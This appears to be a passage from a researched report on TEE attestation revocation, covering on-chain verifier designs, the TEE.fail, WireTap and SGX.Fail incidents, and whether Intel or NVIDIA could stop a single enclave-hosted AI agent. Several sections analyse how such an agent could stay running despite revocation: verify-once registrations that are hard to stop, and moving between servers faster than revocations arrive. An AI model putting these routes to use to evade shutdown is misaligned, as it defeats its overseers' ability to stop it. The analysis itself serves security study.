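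OpenZeppelin (2025) later found a related error in a modified copy of Automata's contracts used by Jovay, a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on another blockchain. When a collateral file was missing, the function that looks up its validity dates returned two zeros, and the next check accepted them as real dates. If the request also gave a time of zero, the missing file counted as valid. Jovay's team corrected the check.

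Flaws in one verifier can affect many projects. According to the Ritual employee's post, Automata's contracts are on 11 main networks, and the projects that use them include ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents.

### Verify once, verify at intervals, or let anyone re-check

Because each check is expensive, developers have to decide how often to repeat it.

In a *verify-once* design, the agent creates a wallet key inside the enclave and puts the wallet's address in a quote. The contract verifies the quote, records the address, and then accepts anything signed with that address's key without checking Intel's data again. Automata promotes a persistent on-chain registry partly as a way to avoid "the overhead of constant hardware re-verification". The agent pays for one check, and a later revocation has no effect on the recorded address.

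In an *interval* design, the recorded address expires after a set time, such as a week, unless the agent submits a new quote. If Intel has revoked the certificate of the agent's machine, the next quote fails and the registration lapses. It also lapses if the agent has stopped running.

In an *open re-check* design, the registration has no expiry date, but anyone can ask the contract to verify the agent's quote again. If the quote fails, the contract cancels the registration. Honest agents don't pay for repeated checks, but an agent whose quote would now fail stays registered until someone asks for a check.

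Verifying attestation only once, at registration, suits builders who want an agent that is hard to stop, because Intel can affect the agent only before it registers. A company that pays the agent to handle customer data would prefer a registration that expires.

### Flashtestations and the open re-check

Flashtestations, a set of contracts for the Unichain blockchain, uses the open re-check design. Unichain's users want proof that block builders, the programs that choose the order of their transactions, follow published rules. These builders run in TDX virtual machines, and an enclave agent could register in much the same way.

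Flashbots' *Flashtestations* describes how a block builder proves onchain that it runs an approved program. The builder's program generates a key pair at start-up and requests a quote with the matching address in the report data. The registry contract calls Automata's contract to verify the quote and records the address. A separate policy contract holds a list of approved programs, identified by their measurements. When the builder produces a block, it signs a proof with its key, and the policy contract confirms that the address is registered and belongs to an approved program, all without involving Intel.

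The developers told the auditors they planned to send a proof every 200 milliseconds, or 432,000 a day. Running a full Intel check on every one would use more than a trillion units of gas a day.

Anyone can call the registry's invalidateAttestation function, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), whose auditors examined the code in August 2025. The function sends a registered quote back through Automata's verifier. If Intel has revoked the machine's PCK certificate and somebody has posted the new revocation list, the quote fails and the registry can cancel the entry. If nobody calls the function, the outdated entry stays valid in the registry. OpenZeppelin lists this reliance on outsiders among the system's trust assumptions.

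A downgrade is less certain to have this effect than a revocation. The registry rejects a quote when Automata's verifier reports a failure, but it's unclear from the audit whether OutOfDate counts as a failure. If it doesn't, an unpatched machine would stay registered after a re-check.

The re-check also uses the old quote, which records the machine's patch level on the day the enclave produced it. If Intel marks that level Revoked, an outsider might be able to cancel the registration even if the operator has since installed every fix. The program could then register again with a new quote.

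The registry's owner and the policy contract's governance can also override the result. The owner can upgrade the registry contract to change any of these rules, which OpenZeppelin calls a central point of control. Governance can remove a program from the approved list, but that would exclude every machine running the same version.

### Fresh quotes without a revocation check

In Jovay's design, a contract can receive new quotes all the time and still miss a revocation. Enclaves attach a quote to the results they submit. If the quote is signed with a new attestation key, the contract runs the full verification and can save the key if the quote passes. Later quotes signed with the same key get a much cheaper check, which confirms the signature but skips the certificates, the revocation lists and the TCB status. The contract can still compare the measurements with an approved list.

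If Intel revoked the machine's certificate, the saved key would keep working until Jovay's contract owner deleted it. OpenZeppelin states this as an assumption of the design. In the version the auditors examined, the deletion function searched the list of keys from the beginning and could have run out of gas if the list was long. Clearing a full list of 10,000 keys in a single transaction would have used 29 million gas. The owner might have had trouble removing keys urgently during an attack. The team rewrote the function.

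### How Phala's key contracts work

Phala's framework dstack, which hosted TEE_HEE, releases keys through a key management service (KMS) that runs in an enclave. A smart contract can be set up to control the KMS's decisions. In that setup, an agent's virtual machine sends its quote to the KMS, which verifies the quote outside the blockchain and then checks the contract to see whether the program's measurements are on the approved list (Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*). If they are, the KMS releases the keys.

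So the KMS software, not the contract, has to check whether Intel has revoked a machine. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) found that it did not, because Phala had left out the revocation checks when it rewrote Intel's quote verification library in another programming language. The auditors downloaded Intel's current revocation list in June 2025, and it already included machine certificates revoked for "Key Compromise". A KMS using Phala's library would have released keys to any of those machines if the rest of its quote was valid. zkSecurity rated the problem low in severity, and Phala added the missing checks. Any service still running the older library will lack these checks until its operator updates it.

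The host may also be able to delay a revocation. It gives each dstack virtual machine a configuration file that includes the address of the server for Intel's collateral, and zkSecurity found that the measurements don't cover this file. The host could point the virtual machine to a server with an older revocation list that hasn't expired, which might hide a new revocation for up to 30 days. It can't forge a list, because Intel signs them. Phala responded by publishing its reasons for considering it unnecessary to measure the file.

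Several parties control the list of approved programs. Phala operates one shared contract on Ethereum and another on Base, a separate blockchain, and each application has its own contract. Changes to the list need signatures from several keyholders and then a waiting period, called a timelock. Lit Protocol, which uses the system, says it cannot change the list by itself. The waiting period gives users time to object if somebody tries to approve a malicious program, but it would also delay keyholders who wanted to remove an agent's program after a security failure.

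These checks happen only when a program requests its keys, so revocation does not affect an agent that already has its keys until the agent restarts.

### Networks that check nodes when they join

A TEE network is a blockchain or similar system whose nodes run in enclaves. It can face a more serious problem than a contract that pays an agent, because a node may receive secrets shared by the whole network when it joins. On Secret Network, a node that passes attestation receives the consensus seed, from which the network derives its shared keys. If Intel later revokes the node's certificate, the network can stop working with the node but can't erase the seed from it. The Ritual employee's post argues that adding operators makes false results easier to detect, but also makes a secret more likely to leak if those operators hold it.

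According to the same post, Secret Network admits nodes hosted on Microsoft Azure without manual approval, because Azure's signature shows that the machine is in Microsoft's data centre. Other nodes need a place on an approved list or a governance vote. These rules apply in addition to Intel's attestation. Part of the ecosystem tightened its admission rules after the attacks of 2025. Other projects that use Automata's verifier add lists of permitted programs or internet addresses, or financial penalties. Any of these measures can exclude a machine that Intel still certifies.

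Oasis, a blockchain that runs confidential applications in enclaves, publishes code that recognises Intel's seven TCB statuses and an eighth called Invalid (Oasis). That part of the code doesn't show which statuses pass or how often a node has to attest again. None of the sources above describes the rules in the contracts that register enclave agents on NEAR, another blockchain.

In the table, "not established" means that these sources do not settle the point.

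| System | What it checks, and when | Statuses that pass | After Intel revokes or downgrades the machine | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automata's verifier | The quote, each time a contract requests it | It returns the status to the calling contract; which statuses count as failures is not established | A quote with a revoked certificate fails once somebody has posted the new list | Developers of the calling contract choose the edition and the accepted statuses |
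| Flashtestations | The quote at registration, and again if anyone requests it | Not established | The registration stands until somebody requests a re-check | The registry's owner, and governance for the approved programs |
| Phala's dstack | The quote and the program's measurements, when the program requests keys | Not established | An updated KMS refuses the next request from a machine with a revoked certificate; the result for OutOfDate is not established | Several keyholders, after a waiting period, for the approved programs |
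| Jovay | The full quote once for each attestation key, then only signatures and, optionally, measurements | Not established | The saved key works until the owner deletes it | The contract's owner |
| Secret Network | The node's attestation when it joins, plus Azure's signature or an approval | Not established | Not established | A governance vote can admit nodes; who sets the status rule is not established |
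| Oasis | Its code recognises eight statuses; when nodes attest is not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| NEAR's agent contracts | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### How long a revoked agent stays accepted

The longest time that a contract can go on accepting an agent after Intel decides to revoke its machine is:

acceptance time = P + C + R

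P is the time Intel takes to publish the new revocation list. C is the time from publication until the verifier has the list, which a contract gets only when somebody posts it on the chain. R is the time from the list's arrival until the contract next checks the agent. P + C + R is the longest possible delay, which occurs if the agent passed its last check just before the new list arrived.

Suppose a contract requires a new quote every seven days, and a company posts Intel's latest files on the chain once a day. On 1 March, Intel learns that somebody has copied a machine's attestation key. It publishes the revocation on 3 March, and the company posts it on 4 March. An agent on the machine submitted its weekly quote an hour earlier and passed. Its next quote is due on 11 March, and the contract rejects it:

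2 + 1 + 7 = 10 days

If the company posted a new revocation list only when the old one expired, C could be as long as 30 days, and the total would rise to 39. Posting the list daily would shorten the total by 29 days. Providing a quote every day instead of every seven days would shorten it by only six, and the agent would pay seven times as much for gas.

Now suppose the contract uses the open re-check design with the same publishing and posting times. A company that competes with the agent runs a program that looks for revoked machines every six hours:

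2 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25 days

The competitor can compare the certificates of registered agents with Intel's published list on its own computer, without paying gas. If it finds a match, it pays about 0.009 ETH to have the contract check again. If nobody has posted the new list yet, the competitor could post it before requesting that check. But if no competitor or customer checks, R has no limit and the revoked agent stays registered indefinitely.

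The same is true of a verify-once registration that never expires. Even if Intel published a revocation within minutes and somebody posted it within the hour, the contract would never use it.

If Intel instead marked the agent's machine OutOfDate and the contract used the standard edition, P would be about a year. With the weekly quotes and daily posting in the example, the contract could accept the agent for 365 + 1 + 7 = 373 days, or longer if its developers had chosen to accept OutOfDate machines.

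### When expired collateral shuts out honest agents

A contract that enforces Intel's expiry dates can also reject machines that Intel has never revoked, if the files it uses to check them have expired. Checking a TDX machine takes at least three files that expire after 30 days, and each blockchain needs its own copies. To serve one processor class on 11 networks, somebody has to post at least 33 files every 30 days.

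Automata's *DCAP Services* describes a service that keeps these files current automatically, but the service does not support older copies of the contracts that outsiders have deployed. An agent that depends on one of those copies needs someone else to update the files, or may have to update them itself.

How a lapse affects agents depends on the contract's design. In a verify-once design, existing agents are unaffected, but new agents and agents that have moved to a new server and created a new key cannot register. In an interval design, agents lose their registration one by one as their next quotes come due, even if their operators maintain the machines well. With a seven-day interval, a seven-day lapse could remove every registered agent.

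Anyone can request a re-check, and even an honest agent's quote fails while the collateral is out of date, so a competitor who notices the expired file could have the agent's registration cancelled. The agent could register again once somebody posted new files, but it would have to go through another full check and might lose a job or a payment in the meantime. Anyone relying on the registry can watch the expiry dates, so an agent's operator could prevent this by making sure new files arrive in time.

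The company that runs the verifier can also cause verification to fail. Automata's contract can charge a fee for each check. In the first version of Flashtestations that OpenZeppelin examined, the registry sent no payment, so every call would have failed if Automata had switched the fee on. Nobody could have registered a new builder or cancelled an old registration, so revoked machines would have stayed on the list. The developers changed the code to handle the fee. Jovay's contracts also sent no payment, and OpenZeppelin listed a zero fee as one of the conditions for that system to work.

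If developers fixed the evaluation data number in the code of a contract that nobody can modify, every quote would fail once Intel dropped that number from its signed list, stopped renewing the matching files, and the last copies expired. Developers can avoid this by requesting "standard" or "early" instead of a fixed number, because Automata's store then works out the current number from Intel's list.

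Developers could reduce the damage from a lapse by letting agents already registered keep their status for a grace period if the only problem is an expired file. This would slow the response to real revocations, because an expired list does not show whether Intel has added the agent's machine to the new one. In the weekly example, with a store that refreshes only when its files expire, a five-day grace period would raise the maximum acceptance time from 39 days to 44.

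## What happened when attestation was withdrawn in practice?

The weekly quotes and daily postings in the examples above are invented, but in 2025 Intel revoked a real key that people were openly misusing, and the dates show how long the process took. In most of the other cases on record, either networks that rely on Intel's attestation shut out machines that Intel still certified, or Intel repeatedly postponed its planned dates for enforcing updates or retiring a service.

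### The key behind the TEE.fail bot

Chuang and colleagues published *TEE.fail* on 28 October 2025. They had used physical access to a server to obtain a genuine signing key from a machine that Intel rated UpToDate. They also built a public bot that produced fake quotes signed with a genuine key.

They had obtained the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues' later summary of the work, *Poster*. Whoever holds a PCK can certify as many new attestation keys as they like. Blocking one would therefore achieve little, so Intel had to revoke the PCK certificate.

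In a notice to verifiers, Intel said it had updated its revocation lists to limit the effect of the bot's quotes. It asked them to check that their copy of the PCK list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, twelve days after the disclosure. With the new list, the bot's SGX and TDX quotes should both fail, because both depend on the PCK.

Those twelve days are the publication delay, P in the formula above, if the count starts at the disclosure. Intel already knew about the research by then, because the researchers reported it before they published. A verifier that downloaded the old list just before the change, and refreshed only when its copy expired, could have accepted the bot's quotes until about 9 December, 42 days after the disclosure.

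The bot came with a zip file containing a sample verification tool and a saved copy of the revocation list. Intel warned that the tool would still accept the bot's quotes because the saved copy was out of date. Anyone who used it to check the revocation would have wrongly concluded that Intel had done nothing.

Intel could not solve the problem through a TCB recovery because it had no fix to offer. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the part of the processor responsible. The server the key was extracted from was already at the best patch level, so its security version numbers matched those of an uncompromised, fully patched server. If Intel had marked that level Revoked, verifiers would have rejected every machine of the same class, and the operators would have had no update to install.

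On the day that Chuang and colleagues published, Intel also announced that attacks of this type remained outside the scope of what SGX and TDX protect against. It can therefore revoke keys only one at a time, as it learns of them, and its notice asked anyone who suspected misuse of a genuine key to report it. A public bot is easy to notice, but if somebody extracted a key and used it quietly for a single forged enclave, Intel might never learn that the key needed revoking.

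There is no record of any service or agent stopping because of this revocation. The certificate presumably belonged to a machine in the researchers' own laboratory, and that machine could still compute after 9 November, like any other revoked server.

### What the networks changed

Several of the TEE.fail researchers had helped disclose an earlier, related attack, WireTap, on 30 September 2025. WireTap also extracted a genuine key, from third-generation Xeon Scalable servers running SGX, and the researchers tested it on four blockchain networks. TEE.fail extended the result to newer servers and to TDX, and was tested on more projects.

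| Project | What the researchers showed | What its operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Network | A forged enclave joined the test network and received its secret seed | Suspended new nodes, set up an approved list and changed the seed |
| Phala | WireTap worked against its SGX network, and TEE.fail against dstack | Closed its SGX infrastructure and later joined a scheme that checks where machines are |
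| Crust and IntegriTEE | WireTap worked against their software | Moved to other technology or added approved lists, according to the Ritual employee's forum post |
| BuilderNet | TEE.fail worked against a laboratory copy, not the live system | Changed nothing, since it already admitted only approved operators |
| Automata's test network | The on-chain verifier accepted a forged TDX quote | Not established |

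Secret Network added protections in upgrade 1.22, before WireTap became public. Its developers stopped accepting new nodes and drew up a list of trusted ones, including the validators that maintain the blockchain. They had no evidence that anyone else had obtained the network's seed, but they replaced it. Although Intel had revoked nothing, new nodes could not join, even honest ones with valid quotes. Existing nodes on the list kept running.

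Phala went further and ended some work that was already running. On the day of the WireTap disclosure, Phala (2025) announced that it would admit no new SGX workers and told node operators to take the existing ones out of service. It said that Phala Cloud and dstack, the framework that hosted TEE_HEE, were unaffected because they did not use SGX.

Phala presented TDX as the safer hardware to move to, saying that WireTap did not affect it and that it was hardened against this kind of physical attack. Exactly four weeks later, TEE.fail forged a TDX quote with the status UpToDate and broke the protections of applications built on dstack, so Phala's change of hardware had not removed the weakness.

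BuilderNet, which Flashbots and others run to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, needed no emergency change. Its operators must use approved cloud providers, and a new machine needs a permitted internet address as well as a valid quote. Flashbots said that the attacks were among the threats it had planned for, and that a forged quote would not get past both controls. Oasis reported that its network kept running while others made emergency upgrades.

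The Ritual employee reports in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that every network that published a response either already controlled admission by some means beyond attestation or added such a control afterwards. This finding leaves out networks that published nothing, and Ritual is building a competing network. But the WireTap researchers had already advised networks not to let arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes.

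Admission controls became necessary because an attestation quote does not show where a machine is. Flashbots points out that a server in a locked data centre and one in an attacker's basement produce the same evidence. Networks therefore began looking for someone other than Intel to vouch for a machine's location.

After TEE.fail, Secret Network announced one such scheme, Proof of Cloud, with Phala, NEAR, Oasis, Nillion and other projects. Members verify that one another's servers are housed at cloud providers that prevent physical access. According to the Ritual employee's 2026 post, only the most basic level was in operation, in which people inspect individual machines, and smart contracts could not yet read the results. Intel has published its own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, but the tools for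 it were not yet available.

These changes would most affect an agent running as a node on such a network when it tried to move. If its server was on the approved list, it could continue as before. If it tried to copy itself to an unlisted server, the network could refuse the copy even though Intel's certificate for that server was valid. People, either a developer or voters in a governance process, would then decide whether the agent could move.

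### Secret Network in 2022

Secret Network had stopped admitting new machines once before, when Intel was still rating vulnerable machines as trusted. In 2022, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined in *SoK* how well Intel's recovery process protected two products that relied on SGX, Secret Network and PowerDVD, a film-playing program for computers.

The researchers bought a server with a publicly disclosed flaw and registered it as a node. It passed attestation, so the network sent it the seed that protects every user's private transactions. The researchers obtained the seed and the machine's attestation key. They needed no deposit because the network gave the seed to any node that passed attestation, even one that took no part in producing blocks. To demonstrate the danger without exposing other users, they decrypted only their own transactions.

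The dates come from SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website, and from their paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers of one of the flaws report it to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The researchers confirm that it works against Secret Network and begin disclosing this to its developers |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network freezes the registration of new nodes |
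| 2 November 2022 | Registration reopens for processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery begins for some machines |
| January 2023 | Scheduled recovery for some popular servers and desktop computers |

For 56 days after the flaw became public, anyone could register a vulnerable machine and receive the seed. Intel's attestation service would have kept rating such machines as trusted for at least another 56 days. Intel's original plan allowed the recovery to happen as late as 7 March 2023, 210 days after the disclosure, and van Schaik and colleagues say Intel moved the date up only after they contacted the company.

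Intel had a reason to wait, because most operators depended on their computer's manufacturer for the BIOS update. The researchers measured how long six manufacturers took to release updates for six serious SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer had covered half its affected products after 52 days. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125. These figures assume that every product the researchers counted eventually got a fix, so the true delays may be longer.

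Secret Network's developers blocked new node registrations themselves, without waiting for Intel. Under the older EPID scheme, a company needed an Intel credential called an SPID key to have its quotes verified. The developers revoked their own key, and from then on anyone who tried to register a node got an error instead of a signed report from Intel, regardless of where the machine was or how well its operator had patched it.

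The freeze did not affect nodes that had already joined, because each had sealed its copy of the seed to its own processor and did not have to attest again after a reboot. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze might have been vulnerable. SGX.Fail warned that somebody who had registered such a machine in time could extract the seed from it months or years later, without contacting the network again. An attacker could also have prepared a machine without leaving a registration on the blockchain, and the estimate would not include it.

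At the time, the network had no practical way to replace the seed, so it could not promise privacy for past transactions, or for new ones until it developed a way to do so. By the time of WireTap, it could change the seed. SGX.Fail also suggested that the network freeze registration automatically as soon as a new flaw becomes public, without waiting for Intel's verdict. The developers said they would seek earlier warnings from Intel, according to Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All*.

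CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, made the opposite choice. It keeps the keys for high-definition discs inside an SGX enclave, and its server sends them out only after attestation. Intel's service reported unpatched machines as out of date, but the server sent them the keys anyway. CyberLink's customers are ordinary film viewers, and few of them would install a BIOS update to watch a disc.

The researchers obtained a genuine attestation key from an outdated machine and used it to get the disc keys. They expected CyberLink to keep accepting outdated machines even after they told the company about the problem. Intel had downgraded these machines, but that did not stop the researchers because CyberLink, the relying party, had decided to ignore the downgrade.

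### Dates that Intel moved

The recovery that began in November 2022 was part of a longer series of changes to Intel's timetable. Earlier that year, Intel had planned for its attestation service to start enforcing the first batch of 2022 security updates on 21 June in the test environment and on 19 July in the live one. Intel then withdrew both dates and set a goal of no later than 18 April 2023, nine months after the original live date.

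Intel's reasons were that partners had asked for a change and that the updates had caused functional problems on some affected products, though it said these problems did not make the security fixes less effective. In early November 2022, Intel shortened the delay again by publishing plans for recoveries in the last quarter of that year.

An operator who had ignored the summer's updates therefore lost nothing on 19 July. An agent on that operator's server would have kept its good status through the summer, and neither the agent nor anyone dealing with it could have known in July when that status would change. The timetable depended on what Intel heard from its business partners and, later in the year, from researchers.

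Intel postponed another shut-off in 2025. Verifiers download revocation lists and other collateral through numbered versions of Intel's certification service. Intel had planned to retire versions 2 and 3 on 31 October, but it extended the date to 30 April 2026 in a notice on its support forum.

That extension mattered for TEE.fail. Intel told verifiers to fetch a revocation list newer than 9 November and gave addresses for versions 2, 3 and 4. Under the original plan, the two older addresses would have closed nine days earlier, and software that still used them could not have downloaded the new list. Strict verifiers would have rejected uncompromised machines once their stored lists expired, while verifiers that ignored expiry dates would have kept accepting the bot's quotes.

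### The end of the older attestation service

Intel confirms on its website that it discontinued its attestation service for EPID quotes, including every version of the interface, on 2 April 2025. Many of the processors that used the service had passed the end of their servicing lifetime, and newer ones support only the current scheme. Intel offered customers two replacements, its Trust Authority service and the certificates and collateral that relying parties can check themselves.

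Users had plenty of warning. Intel said in its *End of Life Announcement* that it had already limited access to the test version of the service from 29 September 2024, six months before the closure. Secret Network told its node operators about the coming change even earlier, when it proposed an upgrade for 21 May, apparently in 2024, more than ten months before the closure. The upgrade let its nodes attest under the current scheme and run on newer Xeon servers.

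Only Intel's service could verify an EPID quote, so projects could not use stored files to keep verifying quotes after it closed. From 2 April 2025, a project that had not migrated could not admit machines using EPID. Machines admitted earlier were less affected, provided the project did not ask them to attest again.

Under the old scheme, attestation also took longer as more keys in a machine's group were revoked. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that if an attacker compromised about 720,000 machines in one group and published their keys, revoking those keys would make each attestation in the group take about an hour, at roughly five milliseconds per key. Intel would then have had to choose between leaving the leaked keys valid and making attestation almost unusable for the group's honest machines.

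No project is known to have stopped on the day of the closure. Secret Network continued on the new scheme, and some of its old hardware kept running for months after the service closed. In October 2025, Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades* said that machines with end-of-life processors, the Xeon E-22xx series and older, could continue to run until an upgrade planned for early December, which would block them. Operators had about two months to find newer machines and have them added to the approved list. So the network had to write its own rule to remove processors that it already regarded as obsolete.

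After Intel dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, CyberLink concluded that PowerDVD could no longer support high-definition disc playback on them or on the latest versions of Windows. It advised customers who wanted the feature to stay with seventh- to tenth-generation Core processors. People who bought new computers lost the feature, although Intel had not revoked anything on the old ones. It is unclear whether a new installation on an old computer could still obtain its disc keys after April 2025.

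### Whether any agent stopped

No AI agent is known to have stopped because Intel or NVIDIA withdrew its attestation. None of the events above involved an agent losing its keys, counterparties or ability to restart because of a vendor's decision.

The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one could easily go unnoticed. zkSecurity's audit of dstack found that Intel's revocation list in June 2025 contained certificates revoked for key compromise, but an outsider can't tell from the list what was running on the machines. When a company's software refuses an agent's quote, the agent gets an error, and the company has no reason to announce the refusal. Enclave agents are also recent, since TEE_HEE launched in October 2024, and most of the precedents concern networks of servers.

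TEE.fail harmed the credibility of projects that agents use but left them running. The Ritual employee's post reports that the TEE.fail paper named ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, among the projects that lose their guarantees if Automata's verifier accepts a forged quote. An attacker with a genuine key could pass off an ordinary program as an agent running in an enclave and read its secrets. The real agents' quotes would still verify, but a counterparty would have less reason to trust them. In *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a thread on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, one participant raised the same worry about NEAR's Shade Agents, which run in confidential virtual machines. The first reply had argued that WireTap changed little, because projects should never have relied on the security of a single SGX machine.

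The clearest loss of access came from a hardware failure. In October 2025, IntegriTEE, one of the four networks in the WireTap tests, lost access to its users' shielded funds after hardware failed at its cloud provider, according to WagMedia, a news site that covers Polkadot. The company behind the network soon decided to wind down, citing the failure along with financial, technical and adoption problems. OnFinality's *Where do you find Integritee RPC endpoints now?* dates the network's shutdown to 11 November.

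The affected users had until 30 November to submit their details and recover their money through a governance process. An agent that lost the only key to an ordinary Ethereum wallet would have no such process.

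## Can a vendor stop one agent without stopping others?

Intel's revocation of the key behind the TEE.fail bot seems to have affected only its target. Intel directed verifiers to a single updated revocation list, which covers machines certified by the Platform CA, and there is no record of anyone else losing attestation. But the machine with that key was presumably in a laboratory, while a rented server usually has several customers. Intel can work out from a published quote which server an agent uses, but it can't revoke one program on that server without revoking the others.

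### What a quote reveals about its machine

A quote normally comes with the machine's PCK certificate, which contains up to two 16-byte identifiers. The Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) belongs to the processor or, on a server with several, to the whole machine. The Platform Instance ID (PIID) appears only in certificates from the Platform CA. According to Intel's specification, neither depends on the machine's patch level. If an agent publishes quotes before and after a security update, readers can compare the identifiers to see whether the agent is still on the same server. The certificate also gives the processor class, which reveals much less because many machines share it.

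Reading the identifiers takes no special access. An Intel moderator, Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, announced a free-standing tool that extracts the PIID from a quote or a certificate. Intel itself could get from a published quote to a revocation in three steps:

1. It reads the PPID from the certificate in the quote.
2. It looks up every certificate it has issued for that PPID. Intel's certification service already does this for operators, returning one certificate for each patch level.
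3. It adds those certificates to the revocation list.

TEE_HEE's builders published its quote, so Intel could have done this to the agent's server in the first week.

Intel first has to obtain a quote, however. Relying parties now check quotes against files they have downloaded, so Intel does not normally see the quotes. If an agent sends its quotes only to a key service and a few customers, Intel is unlikely to obtain one unless a recipient passes it on. An agent that submits a full quote to a smart contract permanently publishes its server's identifiers. A zero-knowledge proof could keep the identifiers off the blockchain if its public output omits them.

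The quote does not show who runs the server, but Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are meant to. In the draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), all Intel employees, specify that each signed statement links a PIID to the owner's name, preferably its internet domain. They warn that the PIID can be used to track a machine across attestations, and that everyone who receives the statement can see the owner's name.

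That would tell anyone trying to stop a particular agent which hosting company to contact. The company can switch off one virtual machine and leave its neighbours running, which Intel cannot do. The Ritual employee's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that Google was working on a way to link TDX quotes to individual virtual machines in its cloud.

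### How the older scheme hid the machine

Intel's older scheme, EPID, hid which processor in a group had signed a quote, so nobody could have used an EPID quote to look up a server's certificate. Anati's 2016 slides describe SGX attestation as "anonymous".

Intel could still have excluded the server without identifying it, by putting one of the server's EPID signatures on a revocation list. An agent on that server could then have lost access to services even though its host remained anonymous.

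EPID also let Intel target individual programs, because Intel's own service checked the quotes and each quote contained the program's measurement. Intel could in principle have rejected quotes from one program on every machine, although there is no record that it did. Intel has since closed that service and now sees measurements only when a relying party sends quotes to Intel's Trust Authority service. It could reject a single program's quotes there, but this would not affect relying parties that verify quotes themselves.

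### Every customer on a server shares its certificate

According to Intel's setup guide, the Quoting Enclave on the host signs the quotes for all the protected virtual machines on a server, so they all depend on the same PCK certificate. A bank's database and an AI agent on the same server would send verifiers the same certificate, and both would fail attestation if Intel revoked it.

Intel has no record of who a machine operator's customers are. It certifies a machine when the operator registers it and does not learn what the operator later runs on it, so it could not tell from its own files how many other customers a revocation would affect.

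A downgrade is even less precise, since it applies to every server of the same processor class at the same patch level. NVIDIA can sometimes be more selective because it certifies each GPU separately. If a host assigns a GPU to only one customer, revoking that GPU's certificate affects only that customer, though the host could then assign the customer another GPU. Cancelling an API key would also affect only one customer, while revoking a driver version would affect everyone who uses it.

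### One shared server, worked through

Suppose an agent runs on a server at a cloud company. The figures are invented, and the example makes five assumptions:

- The server has 20 customers with one protected virtual machine each, and the agent is one of them.
- Eight of the other 19 deal with relying parties that check revocation lists.
- The company has 500 servers of the same processor class, each with 20 customers, and no customer uses two servers.
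- One hundred of those servers, including the agent's, are at the same patch level.
- All 500 run the same version of the TDX Quoting Enclave.

If Intel revokes all of the server's certificates, 20 customers can no longer produce a quote that passes a full check. Eight of the agent's neighbours soon notice because their counterparties start to refuse them, but the other 11 may never find out. Whether the agent notices also depends on its counterparties. If, like TEE_HEE, it deals only with websites and an Ethereum wallet, the revocation disrupts eight uninvolved customers but not the agent's business.

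The table shows how many customers each action would reach.

| Action | Customers affected at this company | Customers affected elsewhere |
|---|---:|---|
| The host switches off the agent's virtual machine | 1 | None |
| A relying party refuses the agent's measurement | 1, if nobody else runs the program | Anyone running the same program, in their dealings with that relying party |
| NVIDIA revokes the certificate of a GPU that only the agent uses | 1 | None |
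| Intel revokes the server's certificates | 20 | None |
| Intel marks the server's patch level OutOfDate | 2,000 | All customers on servers of that class at that level |
| Intel rejects that version of the Quoting Enclave | 10,000 | All customers on TDX machines with that version |
| Intel lets its TCB signing certificate expire | 10,000 | All users of SGX or TDX attestation whose verifiers enforce expiry dates |

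The fifth row's 2,000 customers come from 100 servers with 20 customers each. To reach one agent this way, Intel would also downgrade 1,999 other customers at this company alone.

### Refusing one program

A relying party can block agents more precisely than Intel can because it sees the measurement. It can refuse quotes with one agent's measurement and still accept quotes from other agents on the same server.

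A measurement identifies a program, so a relying party that refuses a measurement refuses every copy of that program. If a hundred people run the same unmodified open-source agent, and the measurement does not include their settings, the refusal covers all hundred copies. To single out one copy, the relying party would have to refuse that copy's key or wallet address.

The effect also depends on which measurement the relying party uses. According to the Ritual employee's post, TDX's main measurement on Microsoft's cloud covers a Microsoft program that runs beneath the customer's operating system, and separate measurements cover the customer's own software. A relying party that refused the main measurement would refuse every Azure customer whose machine used the same version of Microsoft's program. Many agents can also share one dstack system image, so to refuse only one of them, a relying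 party would have to check the register that records the individual agent.

If the relying party keeps a list of banned programs, an agent may be able to avoid the refusal by changing a single byte of its program, because that gives the program a new measurement. A list of approved programs is harder to get around because the altered program is not on it. With either list, a refusal binds only the party that makes it. If a KMS refuses the program, the agent cannot get its keys after a restart, but if one of the agent's fifty customers refuses it, the agent loses only that customer.

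### When the agent moves

Revoking a server's attestation does not necessarily stop an agent whose keys come from a key management service (KMS). The host or another company can start the same program on a server that still passes attestation, and the agent regains access to its wallet and accounts.

The cloud company would probably want to move the eight customers who had complained, and it might move all 20. Unless it deliberately left the agent behind, the move would save the agent too.

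Intel could revoke the new server too, but it would first need a quote from that server, and the revocation would affect another set of customers. Suppose the agent moves every ten days and Intel takes 12 days to publish each revocation, as long as it took to update its list after the TEE.fail disclosure. Each revocation would arrive two days after the agent had left. After five rounds, Intel would have revoked five servers and affected 95 other customers, 19 on each server, without reaching the agent. Intel might act much faster if it were pursuing one agent, but it would still have to find the agent again after each move.

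A vendor could also target a KMS. Phala's runs in an enclave, so it has its own server certificate. If Intel revoked that certificate, any agent that checks the KMS before accepting its keys could refuse them, and the revocation would affect agents on many other servers.

### Returning a machine to service after its key leaks

The host is left with a server its customers can no longer use for attestation. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question posted on Intel's support forum after the TEE.fail attack, Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take and when verifiers would start rejecting quotes that depend on the stolen key. The attack works on a machine that is switched off or not yet installed, so Elod worried about second-hand processors whose keys someone might have copied months or years before. Nobody had replied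 by November 2025.

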